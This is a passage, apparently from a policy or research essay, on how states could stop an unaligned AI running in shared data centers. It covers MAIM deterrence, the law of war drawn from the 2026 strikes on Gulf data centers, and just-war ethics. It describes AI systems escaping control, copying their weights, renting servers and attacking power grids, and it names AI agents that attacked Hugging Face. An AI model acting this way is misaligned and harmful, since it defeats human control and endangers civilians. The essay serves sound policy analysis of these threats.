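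Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this is already the default, because sabotage is fairly easy and protection is not. Nobody can defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would make construction take three to five times as long, raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still leave it open to hackers and disloyal staff. They suggest that states agree not to try to protect their data centers, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses.

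"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends building large AI data centers in remote locations, so that an attack on one would not put a city in the crossfire. It draws an analogy to city avoidance, the principle by which the superpowers placed missile silos and command facilities far from large populations.

They argue that, to keep a conflict small, rivals should know in advance which measures to expect and in what order. Their example is a ladder that begins with espionage, then moves to covert sabotage, such as making a training run go slightly wrong, and then to open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them. Next come physical strikes on the same targets, which they consider probably unnecessary, and finally wider hostilities. They want states to improve their cyberattacks so that they don't need missiles. They also want inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report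 only whether a site is complying, so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from a data center that only runs consumer services and leave the latter alone.

Putting data centers in remote places protects people less than it seems to. A data center in a desert may still share a power plant with a city, and two levels of the ladder include attacks on power plants. The people who use the data center may also live anywhere, like the employees whose payrolls an AI might run from Antarctica. A remote site is also a more tempting target, as the AI's own buildings were in the earlier model. Hendrycks and colleagues would presumably accept that added temptation, since they want the threat to be believable, but it gives a government that has misread its rival's project less reason to hold back.

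Covert sabotage is the most useful weapon in the plan for limiting escalation, but it is hard to reconcile with the plan's need for clear warnings. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend it partly because training runs are unpredictable, so sabotage can pass for an ordinary failure. They also insist that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge. A government that thinks a bug ruined its training run has received no warning, and one that blames an ordinary bug on its rival may retaliate for an attack that never happened. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that the proposal needs clearer and earlier red lines before it can work as deterrence. The top of the escalation ladder is also hard to reconcile with city avoidance, since it includes countervalue threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

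### When the opponent is the AI itself

Hendrycks and colleagues consider AIs that escape human control, but MAIM is a threat between states. Much of MAIM's escalation ladder assumes that the AI is unfinished. Corrupting a training run does not affect an AI that has already left training and is renting servers. A physical strike can set back a state's project by years because the project needs an enormous data center. But a finished AI may need far less equipment to run than it took to train, and it may have copies elsewhere.

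The most severe threats are also weaker against an AI than against a state. A state whose AI project has been destroyed still has an economy, an army and cities that its rivals can threaten. An AI may have nothing to lose beyond its computing power, its copies and its money, so once defenders begin striking data centers, they may have no more severe threat to hold in reserve.

In other respects the defenders are better off than a rival state. If the shared data center is in their own country, they can order the provider to close the AI's account instead of using spies or hackers to reach it. No foreign government will treat that as an act of war, although the AI may retaliate. If the data center is abroad and its host government refuses to help, the defenders face the full escalation problem in MAIM, and the AI may retaliate as well.

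Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM requires dangerous capabilities to stay in the hands of rational actors. An unaligned AI may well be more consistent than most governments, but a threat can deter even a rational AI only if it understands the threat and minds losing what is threatened. Rival governments have embassies, treaties and decades of experience to help them judge this about each other, while people and AIs have nothing similar yet.

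Trying to spare consumer services could backfire, because an unaligned AI might itself be a consumer service. Sparing them makes sense when the dangerous project is a secret training run and everything else is harmless. But GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, was on sale in a safeguarded version at the time. A promise never to touch data centers that serve the public could therefore protect the AI that defenders fear.

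City avoidance carries over to AI better than the rest, because it reduces harm to people regardless of what the AI believes or how many levels an escalation ladder has. It moves assets from the shared column of the table to the separable one. But it depends on who chooses the site. Governments can tell companies where to build, but an AI that rents servers chooses from those available, and many of them will still be in cities.

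## What the law of war allows against shared data centers and power grids

Governments can keep some data centers away from cities, but armies already fight around buildings and power lines that civilians also use. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, limits what armies may attack and how much civilian harm they may cause. States wrote it for wars against other states and organized armed groups, so applying it to an AI in a shared data center is an extrapolation.

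An attacker has to determine, in order, whether the target is a military objective, whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and whether it has taken all feasible precautions. Iran's drone attacks in March 2026 gave lawyers a first major case involving commercial data centers.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. On March 1 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Soon afterwards a drone strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. According to Just Security's legal analysis *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, it is unclear whether the Iranians were aiming at that building or at something else.

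Amazon divides each region into availability zones, clusters of one or more data centers, so that customers' services can keep running if one zone fails. w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* quotes Amazon as reporting structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting. Two of the three UAE zones were badly impaired, and some services in the third were also affected because they depended on the other two. Amazon expected recovery to take a long time, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

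People in the UAE lost access to banking, food-delivery and other apps. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, reported that the app and contact center of the bank ADCB were still down after the delivery company Talabat, the trading app Sarwa and several others had recovered. Companies were restoring service by moving to Amazon data centers in Europe, the United States and Asia. EnterpriseAM also lost its website, and its staff restored the missing data by hand from local copies.

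Amazon's accidental outage in Virginia was largely over within a day, but the UAE data centers were still disrupted on March 11, ten days after the strikes. In April the loss of a second zone took the whole Bahrain region offline. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Amazon announced on September 15 that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one particular UAE zone. It was still working on the other two UAE zones, and Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* quotes an update that lists both as affected. Most customers in Bahrain had followed Amazon's advice and moved before the region failed, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026).

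### Military objectives and civilian objects

Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, an object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Every other object is civilian, and nobody may direct an attack at it. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the treaty, but customary law holds them to the same rules.

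The law of war has no middle category for objects that both soldiers and civilians use, commonly called dual-use objects. A dual-use bridge is legally either a military objective or a civilian object. If a data center stores military intelligence and its loss would hinder the enemy's operations, it is a military objective even if it also houses a hospital's servers. The hospital can matter only later, when the attacker weighs civilian harm and chooses a method of attack.

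A commercial data center would usually qualify through its present use or its purpose, meaning its future use. Lawyers disagree about how certain an attacker must be of that future use. Just Security requires near certainty, and treats Amazon's contracts with the US military as irrelevant unless the particular building serves the military. Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at the US Military Academy, require less certainty in Articles of War's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026). They think a contract for military use can be enough evidence of what an enemy intends. Exceptionally powerful computers might also qualify before any military has used them, because an army could run battlefield simulations on them. Many data centers that run advanced AI could fit that description. Alcala and Nasu add that even a valuable server may fail the second condition if the enemy has alternatives,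 and that nobody should presume such infrastructure is a target.

Iranian state television claimed that the Revolutionary Guards attacked the Gulf data centers "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities. An attacker has to establish that role before attacking and, on the prevailing view, must treat an object as civilian if in doubt. No public information shows whether any military used these buildings. The US military buys cloud services from Amazon, but its rules generally require its data to stay in the United States or on its own premises. If it did use the Gulf sites, it more likely ran AI there than stored files, according to Just Security, because time-sensitive operations need computers nearby.

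Lawyers have drawn different conclusions from these facts. Just Security considers the strikes unlawful if no military was using the buildings or was almost certain to use them. Otherwise, it finds too little information to judge. Moffet and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, call the strikes likely war crimes. They may be right, but a war crime depends on what the commanders knew and intended, and a television report is weak evidence of either. Moffet and Travers also report that US and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5, but do not say whether those strikes were lawful.

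If the law of war covered the AI in the running example, the shared data center would probably be a military objective because the AI used rented servers there to break into the regional grid. Copies of the AI elsewhere would complicate this. Just Security argues that destroying one of several stores of military data still brings a definite advantage, but a smaller one, which justifies less civilian harm. Alcala and Nasu suggest that it might not bring the required advantage at all. On either account, the more copies an AI has, the harder it is to attack any one building lawfully.

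### Whether the other tenants count

The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. No formula determines what is excessive, and lawyers also disagree about which harm counts as civilian when a building is shared.

The United States and Israel hold that if an indivisible building is a military objective, the whole building is. On this view, damage to its civilian parts doesn't count, because the proportionality rule covers damage only to civilian objects. Denmark's military manual takes the same position. In *Targeting Dual-Use Structures* (Articles of War, 2021), Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, discusses the Al-Jalaa Tower in Gaza, a twelve-story building that contained apartments and the offices of the Associated Press and Al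 Jazeera. Israel claimed that Hamas was using several floors, gave the occupants an hour's warning and destroyed the whole tower.

The International Committee of the Red Cross agrees that the whole building is a military objective, but says attackers must still weigh the harm to its civilian parts and uses. Otherwise, if a basement held ammunition, attackers could legally ignore the loss of every apartment above it. Schmitt objects that the Red Cross view contradicts the text of the rule and could encourage armies to move into large civilian buildings.

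Suppose the AI in the shared data center uses one hall out of ten, and the defenders can stop it only by firing a missile at the building when nobody is inside. If every other tenant has a working backup elsewhere, nobody will be hurt, but the strike will destroy nine halls of other people's servers. On the American and Israeli view those nine halls don't count, so the strike is lawful even if its military advantage is small. On the Red Cross view the defenders have to justify the loss. They could probably do so if they were preventing a regional blackout, but probably not if the AI were only stealing computing time.

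If the hospital has no backup and several patients are likely to die without their records, the two views differ much less. The patients are not part of the building, and both views count deaths that the attacker can foresee. The dispute therefore matters mostly for property, although the patients are the main reason to hesitate before striking.

Even the American and Israeli view leaves room for argument about property. Israel counts civilian furniture inside a targeted building as collateral damage. Just Security treats servers as part of the building because they are probably fixed to it and networked, but a hospital could argue that its rack is more like furniture and should also count as collateral damage.

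Schmitt proposes a third reading, which he says no state has adopted. If an attacker can find and hit only the rooms the enemy uses, those rooms are the military objective and the others stay civilian. If the attacker cannot, the whole building is the objective. The status of the shared data center would then depend on who attacks it. A government that could get the provider to stop the AI's virtual machines would have to treat the hospital's servers as civilian, while a foreign air force with only missiles could treat the building as one target. Schmitt answers the complaint that this burdens advanced armies by pointing out that other rules already depend on an attacker's capabilities. Another problem is that an army could keep more freedom to bomb by not acquiring precise weapons.

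An AI can read military manuals, so a defender's legal position may affect the AI's estimate of q, the chance that the defenders strike. The American view forbids fewer strikes, so it should make a threat slightly more believable. But policy can also restrain strikes. Israeli officers told Schmitt that their forces' policy is to try to spare the civilian parts of such buildings. Denmark directs its forces to count those parts when they are directly important to protected people, as a hospital's records surely would be.

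### Which losses count

The proportionality rule covers death, injury and damage to objects, and lawyers agree that mere inconvenience doesn't count. Just Security applies this to people in Dubai who had trouble reaching their banking data, which would count only if it led to physical consequences such as severe hunger. If a strike cut off critical medical services, the attacker would have to count the resulting harm to people's health. In the running example, the loss of card payments might not count on the first day but might count heavily after two weeks, if people could no longer buy food.

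Attackers have to consider only harm that they can reasonably foresee. That leaves a large gap in the protection of data centers, because outsiders can rarely find out which services a building hosts. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin, in *The Dangerous Rise of “Dual-Use” Objects in War*, cite the Red Cross position that attackers must do everything feasible to find out. On that position, attackers could not use their ignorance as an excuse if they had never asked the building's owner for a list of tenants.

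Governments also differ on how far to trace the consequences of an attack. The US military's manual counts "immediate or direct harms" that an attacker can foresee but excludes remote ones, such as jobs lost when a tank factory is destroyed. Yet the United States was among the 88 countries that, by May 2025, had endorsed a 2022 declaration on explosive weapons, promising that their forces would take account of reasonably foreseeable indirect effects on civilians when planning operations in populated areas. The declaration is not legally binding, and the manual's exclusion is still a reason to doubt how much weight American planners would give to a patient who dies a week after an attack.

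Governments have a more basic disagreement about lost data and lost function. *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), a report for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, sorts their positions into two approaches. Under the restrictive approach, a cyber operation is an attack only if it causes physical harm, and data is generally not an object. Under the expansive approach, disabling a system can also be an attack, and the law protects essential civilian data as an object. By the end of 2025, 32 states had published their interpretations of the law of war in cyberspace, and some of them wanted further study before choosing an approach.

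Suppose the defenders send a command that wipes every disk in the shared data center. On the restrictive approach, erasing the payment company's records would not be an attack if nobody was physically harmed, so the proportionality rule would not apply. Erasing the hospital's records probably would be an attack if patients foreseeably died. On the expansive approach, the defenders would have to weigh both losses. The servers burned in the Gulf strikes are physical damage on any reading, but governments disagree in the same way about whether the data that Amazon's customers permanently lost also counts as damage.

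### Precautions on both sides

An attack can pass both tests and still be unlawful if the attacker could have achieved the same result with less harm. Attackers must verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, give effective warning if circumstances allow, and call off the attack if they come to expect excessive harm. The defenders would have to consider asking the shared data center's provider to stop the AI's virtual machines before considering a missile. On the American view, they would owe this care to people in and around the building but not to the hospital's servers.

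Warnings are especially problematic when the target is an AI. An hour's notice was enough to evacuate the Al-Jalaa Tower. At the shared data center, an hour might let the hospital copy its records to another site, but it could also let the AI copy its weights. The defenders could argue that circumstances did not allow a warning, and they would often have a good case.

A side that expects attacks must also take feasible steps to protect civilians and civilian objects under its control. Lawyers call these steps passive precautions. Just Security describes three ways a military can do this with data centers. It can stay out of buildings that host civilian services, as South Korea did by creating its own defense data center, so that North Korean attacks on the center in 2017 did not affect civilian data. It can rent separate facilities, such as the self-contained modules that Amazon builds for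 the US Department of Defense. If it has to share, it can avoid buildings that hold critical civilian data such as health records.

Moffet and Travers argue for full physical separation, comparing this to the rule against placing a munitions factory in a residential area. Israel's position suggests the main objection, which is that commercial clouds offer processors and storage that state-owned data centers could not provide alone. The duty to separate extends only to what is feasible, and a government at war can interpret "feasible" in its own favor.

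No court can make an unaligned AI separate its servers from a hospital's, but the law can more easily bind the AI's opponents. If a government runs its defensive AI in the same building as a hospital's patient records, it gives the unaligned AI a reason to attack that building. In an armed conflict, the duty of passive precautions would apply to where the government runs its defensive AI, and a government would do well to follow it even when there is no armed conflict.

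### The case against the "dual-use" label

Hathaway and colleagues argue that talk of dual-use objects has weakened the protection of civilians. They trace much of the practice to the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition bombed Iraq's electrical infrastructure and bridges. One of their later examples is a former boarding school near Raqqa, Syria, which an American-led coalition bombed in March 2017. The coalition claimed that only the militant group ISIS used it. Human Rights Watch found that displaced families had been living there and documented at least 40 civilian deaths. The coalition later admitted killing 40 civilians and called the building a "militant multifunctional center".

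They believe that the label casts suspicion on homes, schools and hospitals and makes armies readier to strike them. Their evidence from Iraq and Syria shows that American forces struck a wide range of shared objects and often knew little about how civilians used them. It is harder to show that the label caused the strikes, because an object that meets the treaty's two conditions is a target with or without the label.

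The article's legal proposals would therefore probably matter more than dropping the term. They come from Hathaway and Revkin alone, since Khan, a journalist, took no part in recommending reforms. Hathaway and Revkin want attackers to count the loss of a shared object's civilian use, foreseeable knock-on effects, and the harm that builds up over many strikes. In the shared data center, the defenders would then have to weigh the hospital's lost service as well as the deaths that followed.

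The remaining proposal concerns war-sustaining objects, which help pay for or supply an enemy's war but are not used directly in the fighting. The United States treats these as military objectives and has bombed banks and oil wells that ISIS controlled. Most states and experts consider the connection to military action too remote, and critics warn that the same reasoning would cover every business that pays taxes to the enemy. Supporters reply that the requirement of a definite military advantage rules out attacks on income that the enemy can easily replace or that nobody can trace to its military action.

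This dispute matters for countervalue threats against an AI. The bookkeeping business in the running example does not attack anyone, but it pays for the servers used in the attacks. If the law of war applied, the defenders might be able to treat the business as a target under the American view. Under the majority view they could not, so threatening it would mean threatening to break the law.

Direct replies to the article are hard to find, but other lawyers take up parts of its argument. Alcala and Nasu agree that "dual-use" is misleading but draw nearly the opposite lesson. They argue that because the law has no middle category, an object that meets the test is open to attack even while civilians use it. In his earlier article, Schmitt maintained that losing the use of a structure is not damage under the rule, which counts against the proposal to treat it as damage. Hathaway and Revkin consider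 their proposals the best reading of existing law, but ask states to clarify it because influential governments, especially the United States, disagree.

Mark Lattimer, who directs a civilian-rights organization, warns in *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* (Articles of War, 2026) that if an army declares whole categories of infrastructure dual-use and skips the proportionality analysis, judges may infer that it was really attacking civilians. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted such an inference from some apparently disproportionate attacks in the case of General Galić, who commanded the siege of Sarajevo.

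### Power grids

The US military's manual describes power stations as generally important enough to a state's military functions to be military objectives. Yet in 2022 General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the deliberate targeting of Ukraine's civilian grid a war crime because of the excessive damage and suffering. These positions are compatible only if the legality of a strike depends on the particular station and the expected harm. Lattimer reports that after the United States threatened Iranian power plants in 2026, former senior US military lawyers argued that an army may assess installations one by one, but that comprehensive attacks on civilian infrastructure would be clearly illegal.

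The International Criminal Court has applied the law to a campaign against a national grid. In March 2024 it announced arrest warrants for two Russian commanders, Sergei Kobylash and Viktor Sokolov, over strikes on Ukraine's electricity system. That June it added warrants for Sergei Shoigu, the former defense minister, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff. The charges against the four men include directing attacks against civilian objects and causing excessive incidental harm to civilians.

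The court kept the warrants secret, but gave a short account of its reasoning when it announced the first two. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes targeted civilian objects. They accepted that some installations might have been military objectives, but considered the expected civilian harm from striking those clearly excessive. The case against the commanders therefore does not fail just because some power stations also supplied Ukrainian forces. No trial has tested these findings, and the public account does not explain how the judges weighed the harm, or whether they counted the loss of electricity itself or only the resulting deaths, injuries and damage.

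An older case shows how uncertain such judgments are. In 2013, trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal found that destroying the Old Bridge in Mostar was disproportionate, although the bridge was a military objective. Its loss had cut Muslim residents off from food and medical supplies. In 2017, the appeals judges overturned the conviction on this point, finding that military necessity justified the attack.

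Bombing the substation that supplies the shared data center would be hard to justify at every stage of the legal analysis. The military advantage would be doubtful, at least until the building's diesel generators ran out of fuel. The death estimates in the studies of blackouts in Spain and New York are uncertain, but the studies make it hard for planners to claim that they could not foresee any deaths. Opening a switch would be easier to justify than bombing the substation because the utility could close the switch again. The United States and NATO have used carbon-fiber bombs for a similar reason, to disable electrical systems temporarily instead of destroying them.

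An electromagnetic pulse over a whole country would be much harder to defend, because it would not be directed at any specific military objective. The nearest legal precedent is a 1996 advisory opinion in which the International Court of Justice found that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of war. The court could not decide whether this held in an extreme case of self-defense, when a state's survival was at stake. A government facing an AI that might kill everyone would presumably rely on that uncertainty. The court also concluded that if using a weapon in a certain way would violate the law of war, so would threatening to use it that way. If this applies to an AI, defenders cannot avoid the legal limits by privately deciding never to carry out the threat.

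### Whether the law covers an AI opponent

These rules apply only in an armed conflict, either between states or involving at least one organized armed group. The second kind generally requires that the group have some form of command and that the fighting be fairly intense. None of the legal works discussed above addresses whether an AI could be such a group, so the answer has to come from the general rules.

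The law of war applies most easily to an AI that a state or armed group uses in a war. Its servers are then objects like any others, and the usual tests apply. The law fits an AI fighting for its own goals less well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were organized, in that hundreds of them exchanged messages and worked together, but their intrusion caused so little disruption that it hardly resembled a war. If an AI directed armed drones against a city for weeks, the violence would be intense enough to count as a war, but lawyers would still have to decide whether software can be a party under rules written for people, who can be ordered to respect the law and tried for breaking it.

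A strike abroad could make the law of war apply anyway. Just Security argues that Iran started an armed conflict with the UAE and Bahrain by bombarding them. By the same reasoning, a government that bombed the shared data center without the host country's consent would start a conflict with that country. The building would then be a lawful target only if it contributed to "military action". If the host's forces did not use it and the AI was not a party to any conflict, the building might count as entirely civilian, and the strike would be unlawful however dangerous the AI was. The attacking government could reply that it was fighting the AI, and that breaking into a power grid is military action whoever does it. No source here resolves this. The UN Charter's limits on force between states would be a separate obstacle, and a valid claim of self-defense under the Charter would not relax the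 targeting rules.

If the building is in the defenders' own country and no armed conflict exists, policing and human-rights law govern what officials may do. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, they may use force that is likely to kill only when it is absolutely necessary, for example to defend people from unlawful violence. The convention's right to life covers the hospital's patients but not the AI. Human-rights law gives officials much less room to accept foreseeable civilian deaths than the law of war, which allows an attacker to accept them if they are not excessive. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner with innocent passengers on board.

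Human-rights law allows some risk to bystanders. When armed militants held hundreds of people in a Moscow theater in 2002, Russian forces pumped in gas before storming it, and more than a hundred hostages died. The European Court of Human Rights accepted in 2011 that Russia could use the gas in those circumstances, but found that Russia had violated the right to life by planning the rescue and medical care badly. Defenders who had to shut down the shared data center might also be at fault if they failed to arrange paper records, ambulances and hospital beds elsewhere, even if the shutdown was justified. The state must also take reasonable steps against a known and immediate danger to life, so it could not simply leave the AI running.

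Policing law also covers losses that the law of war may not count. Freezing the payment company's servers interferes with its property and its customers' money, so officials would need legal authority and a proportionate reason, and might owe compensation. They would normally have to try milder measures first, such as ordering the provider to close the AI's account or seizing its rack. A judge may be too slow if an intrusion is spreading through the grid by the minute. Legislatures could partly solve this problem in advance by deciding which official may order an emergency shutdown, what evidence the official needs, and how soon a court must review the order.

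## Whether just-war ethics permits the strike or the threat

Officials with legal authority to shut down the shared data center would still have to decide whether they should, knowing that hospital patients might die. Just-war philosophers and theologians have long argued about attacks that kill bystanders. Nearly all of them had human enemies in mind, so applying their arguments to an AI is an extrapolation.

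### Double effect and accepting risk

The usual starting point is the doctrine of double effect, which Catholic thinkers worked out in the Middle Ages. Under certain conditions, it allows people to cause a death as a side effect of pursuing a good end, but not as a means to that end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, traditional Catholic versions allow no exceptions to the ban on killing as a means.

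Michael Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, gives four conditions for permitting an attack that is likely to harm civilians. The act must be good in itself or at least indifferent, which in war means that it must be a legitimate act of war. Its direct effect must be morally acceptable. The attacker must aim only at that effect, so that harm to civilians is neither a goal nor a means. The good must be great enough to compensate for the harm.

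Suppose the defenders plan to fire a missile at the shared data center while the AI is using its servers there to black out the region. Stopping a blackout is a legitimate purpose, and the loss of the AI's servers is an acceptable effect. Whether the strike would do enough good to justify its harm depends mostly on how many people the blackout would kill and how many patients would die without their records.

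First Things' *Collateral Damage* describes a test of intention from the theologian Oliver O'Donovan. Under this test, attackers intend to harm civilians if the attack would have been pointless had the civilians escaped all harm. If the hospital had moved its records the night before, the missile would still have stopped the blackout, so the defenders do not intend the harm. They would intend it if they cut off a city's power in the hope that desperate residents would hunt down the AI's machines, because that plan would be pointless if everyone had a generator.

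The line is harder to draw when the AI and the hospital run on the same server. Philosophers call the difficulty of separating closely related parts of an action the closeness problem, and *The Doctrine of Double Effect* describes it as one of the hardest problems in applying the doctrine. O'Donovan's test still gives a plausible answer, because the defenders would be just as satisfied if the hospital's half of the server somehow survived.

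Walzer thinks the traditional conditions are too easy to satisfy. His main example is Frank Richards, a soldier in the First World War who shouted into French cellars before throwing bombs into them, in case civilians were hiding there. Shouting was dangerous because it warned any Germans inside, who might have come out shooting. The traditional doctrine would have let him throw the bombs without warning, since his targets were enemy soldiers and the military gains over many cellars would probably have balanced the civilian deaths. Walzer thinks Richards was right to shout, so he adds that attackers must try to reduce the civilian harm they foresee and must accept risks to themselves in doing so.

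Attackers have to accept risk to themselves to spare civilians, up to roughly the point where any more would almost certainly doom the operation or cause losses too heavy for it to be repeated. In 1943 British and Norwegian officials wanted to stop a plant at Vemork, in occupied Norway, from making heavy water for a German atomic bomb. They sent commandos because bombing was more likely to hurt civilians. Thirty-four men died in the first attempt, and the second succeeded without casualties. After the Germans resumed production and tightened security, American planes bombed the plant and killed 22 Norwegian civilians. Walzer thinks double effect justified the bombing by then, but would not have justified it at the start.

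Defenders might face a similar choice at the shared data center. They could send technicians in to disconnect the AI's rack, which would be dangerous if the AI controlled the doors or the gas that puts out fires. On Walzer's view, the defenders should probably try this before firing a missile, even if some technicians might die.

They could also wait an hour while the hospital copies its records, but that would put the whole region at risk, because the AI could use the hour to finish its attack on the grid. Walzer mostly asks soldiers to risk their own lives, and he says less about how far they may endanger one group of civilians to spare another. His closest comparison is a gas company working under a residential street. It owes the residents strict safety standards, but may relax them if a neighboring street is about to explode. Similarly, the defenders could give the hospital less time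 if the grid were closer to failing.

### Innocent shields

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick used the phrase "innocent shields of threats" for people who threaten nobody but would be harmed by the only available means of stopping a threat. His example is people whom an aggressor has strapped to the front of a tank. The hospital's patients are in much the same position, even if the AI chose the building for its low rent rather than because of them.

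Many people think that someone under attack may defend herself even if she is likely to hurt an innocent person being used as a shield, provided she is not trying to. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Libertarianism, Self-Defense, and Innocent Shields* connects this view with the doctrine of double effect.

Jeff McMahan (2018) sets out a stricter view. An innocent bystander has done nothing to lose the right not to be killed, and killing one to save oneself or someone else is not normally the lesser evil. He allows a possible exception if the bystander would unavoidably die soon anyway. He takes the same view of people who threaten others through no fault of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* recounts another of Nozick's cases, in which wind blows a person down a well and she will crush someone trapped at the bottom unless he vaporizes her with a ray gun. Many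 people feel that he may fire. Hospital patients have a stronger claim not to be killed than the falling person does, because they endanger no one.

On the stricter view, the defenders must save many more people than they kill, and not wanting to hurt the patients is not enough to justify the strike. This leaves the case of the shared data center open, because killing three patients to save a thousand people is much easier to defend as the lesser evil than killing one to save one.

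War may weaken the restriction further. In a comment on Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality (4)* (2003), the philosopher Michael Otsuka quotes a note from his own book arguing that ordinary moral constraints "begin to lose their grip" in war. He thinks observing them would be too great a sacrifice if it left people defenseless against a malevolent leadership that used innocent attackers or hid behind shields and hostages. His conclusion covers only the killing of innocent attackers, but he seems to have shields in mind too.

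Nozick also asked, without answering, whether an innocent shield may fight back. If so, the hospital's staff might be justified in keeping out technicians who were also justified in entering. That would be one reason to settle before an emergency who decides.

### Harming the people whom the defenders serve

Free French pilots faced a similar problem in the Second World War when they bombed factories in occupied France. Some flew very low to bomb more accurately, at greater risk to themselves. Walzer thinks soldiers have special obligations to their own civilians because protecting them is the purpose of soldiering, though enemy civilians have the same basic rights. The defenders of the shared data center have such an obligation to the hospital's patients, but they must protect them from the AI's attacks as well as from their own missile. If the AI's blackout would probably kill the same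 patients, destroying the building might be in the patients' interest.

The strike is harder to defend when it kills some of the defenders' people to save others. It could be easier to defend if the people put at risk had consented. Walzer discusses armies that hold a besieged city while its inhabitants starve, and concludes that "Consent clears the defenders, and only consent can do so." He also thinks people have chosen to stay only if they were free to leave. The data center's owner could warn tenants in their contracts that officials may shut the building down, and the hospital could then move its records. But that warning would not secure the consent of a patient who arrives unconscious in an ambulance.

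A city could also vote in advance on a shutdown policy. Suppose every resident has a 3% chance of dying in an AI attack without the policy, and the policy lowers this to 1% for nearly everyone. A woman on a home ventilator has a 10% chance of dying under the policy, because it may cut off her power. She has good reason to refuse, and the votes of residents who have good reason to agree don't amount to her consent. Real blackouts can concentrate harm in this way. Women aged 85 and over accounted for more than half of the estimated excess deaths in Spain during the 2025 blackout.

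Farrell, in *Justification of Deterrent Violence*, derives the right of self-defense from a principle for distributing harm. If someone's wrongful conduct forces another person to choose between harming the wrongdoer and suffering harm, the harm may fall on the wrongdoer. This principle supports destroying the AI's servers but not harming the woman on the ventilator. The defenders can still distribute the harm more fairly. If giving her a battery lowers her risk under the policy to 2%, she is better off with the policy than without it. The companies that built or hosted the AI could be made to pay for the battery.

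People in other countries usually have no vote. A US electromagnetic pulse against a rogue AI would cut off power in countries whose governments had not agreed and might think the danger exaggerated. Those people would also benefit if the pulse saved everyone, but that would not mean they had agreed to it. The case for acting without their consent is strongest when there is no time to ask and the danger to them is well established. It is much weaker if their government has already considered the plan and refused.

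### When extinction is at stake

The possibility that an AI will kill everyone seems to override these worries. If everyone will otherwise die, any attack that leaves some people alive looks proportionate. The people it kills would have died soon anyway, which is roughly McMahan's exception.

The argument works only if extinction is otherwise certain and the attack has a real chance of preventing it. If the AI has only a 1% chance of killing everyone, most of the attack's victims would probably have lived without the attack. Vermeer's condition for an electromagnetic pulse shows how the second requirement can fail, since an attack that hurts people more than it hurts the AI may leave them less likely to survive. Even an attack that would help is wrong if a less harmful one would help as much.

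Walzer's idea of a supreme emergency allows much more than double effect does. He thinks a political community may deliberately kill innocent people if it has no other way to avert a danger that is imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind. His example is Britain between the fall of France in 1940 and the summer of 1942, when a Nazi victory looked close and bombers seemed the only means of attacking Germany. He describes bombing German cities then as wagering a definite crime against an immeasurable evil. By July 1942 the Soviet Union and the United States had made other ways of winning possible, so the exception no longer applied. Most of the German civilians killed in the bombing died after that.

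Defenders who strike the shared data center wouldn't need this exception, because they are not trying to kill anyone. They might need it to cut off a continent's power if the expected deaths exceeded what they could otherwise justify. But Walzer requires the danger to be imminent, which rules out an early attack, and by the time an AI is an imminent danger, it may have spread too far for a shutdown to work. Dropping the requirement would be risky because governments often exaggerate distant dangers. A possible compromise is to require that the last good chance to act be imminent, though that would also be easy to abuse.

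Walzer also argues that if a total victory requires killing enormous numbers of people, the attackers should settle for less. He thinks the United States should have tried negotiating with Japan in 1945 before using atomic bombs to obtain unconditional surrender. By the same reasoning, defenders who could safely confine an AI to a few isolated machines should not destroy a country's power grid to eliminate the AI's last copy.

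Absolutists reject supreme emergency because it permits direct attacks on civilians, which Paul Ramsey said could never be justified. Ramsey did accept that in war extensive collateral damage "may still be knowingly done lest worse befall" (quoted in Pavlischek 2010). Other critics accuse Walzer of incoherence, because he defends rights against calculations of benefit and then gives them up when the stakes are highest. Walzer himself denies that individuals may kill innocent people to save their own lives, and admits he is not sure he can explain why communities may. If an AI threatened all of humanity, the special status of communities would matter less, but the objection about rights would remain.

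He also declines to put numbers on the probabilities. Defenders facing an AI might have to, because they may disagree about whether the danger exists. Suppose shutting down the world's power grids would certainly kill 100 million of 8 billion people and would halve the chance that the AI kills everyone. One group of experts puts that chance at 10% without a shutdown, and another puts it at 0.1%. The table compares expected deaths.

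| Chance that the AI kills everyone | Expected deaths without a shutdown | Expected deaths with a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (worried experts) | 800 million | 495 million |
| 5.05% (average) | 404 million | 299 million |
| 1% (geometric mean) | 80 million | 140 million |
| 0.1% (skeptical experts) | 8 million | 104 million |

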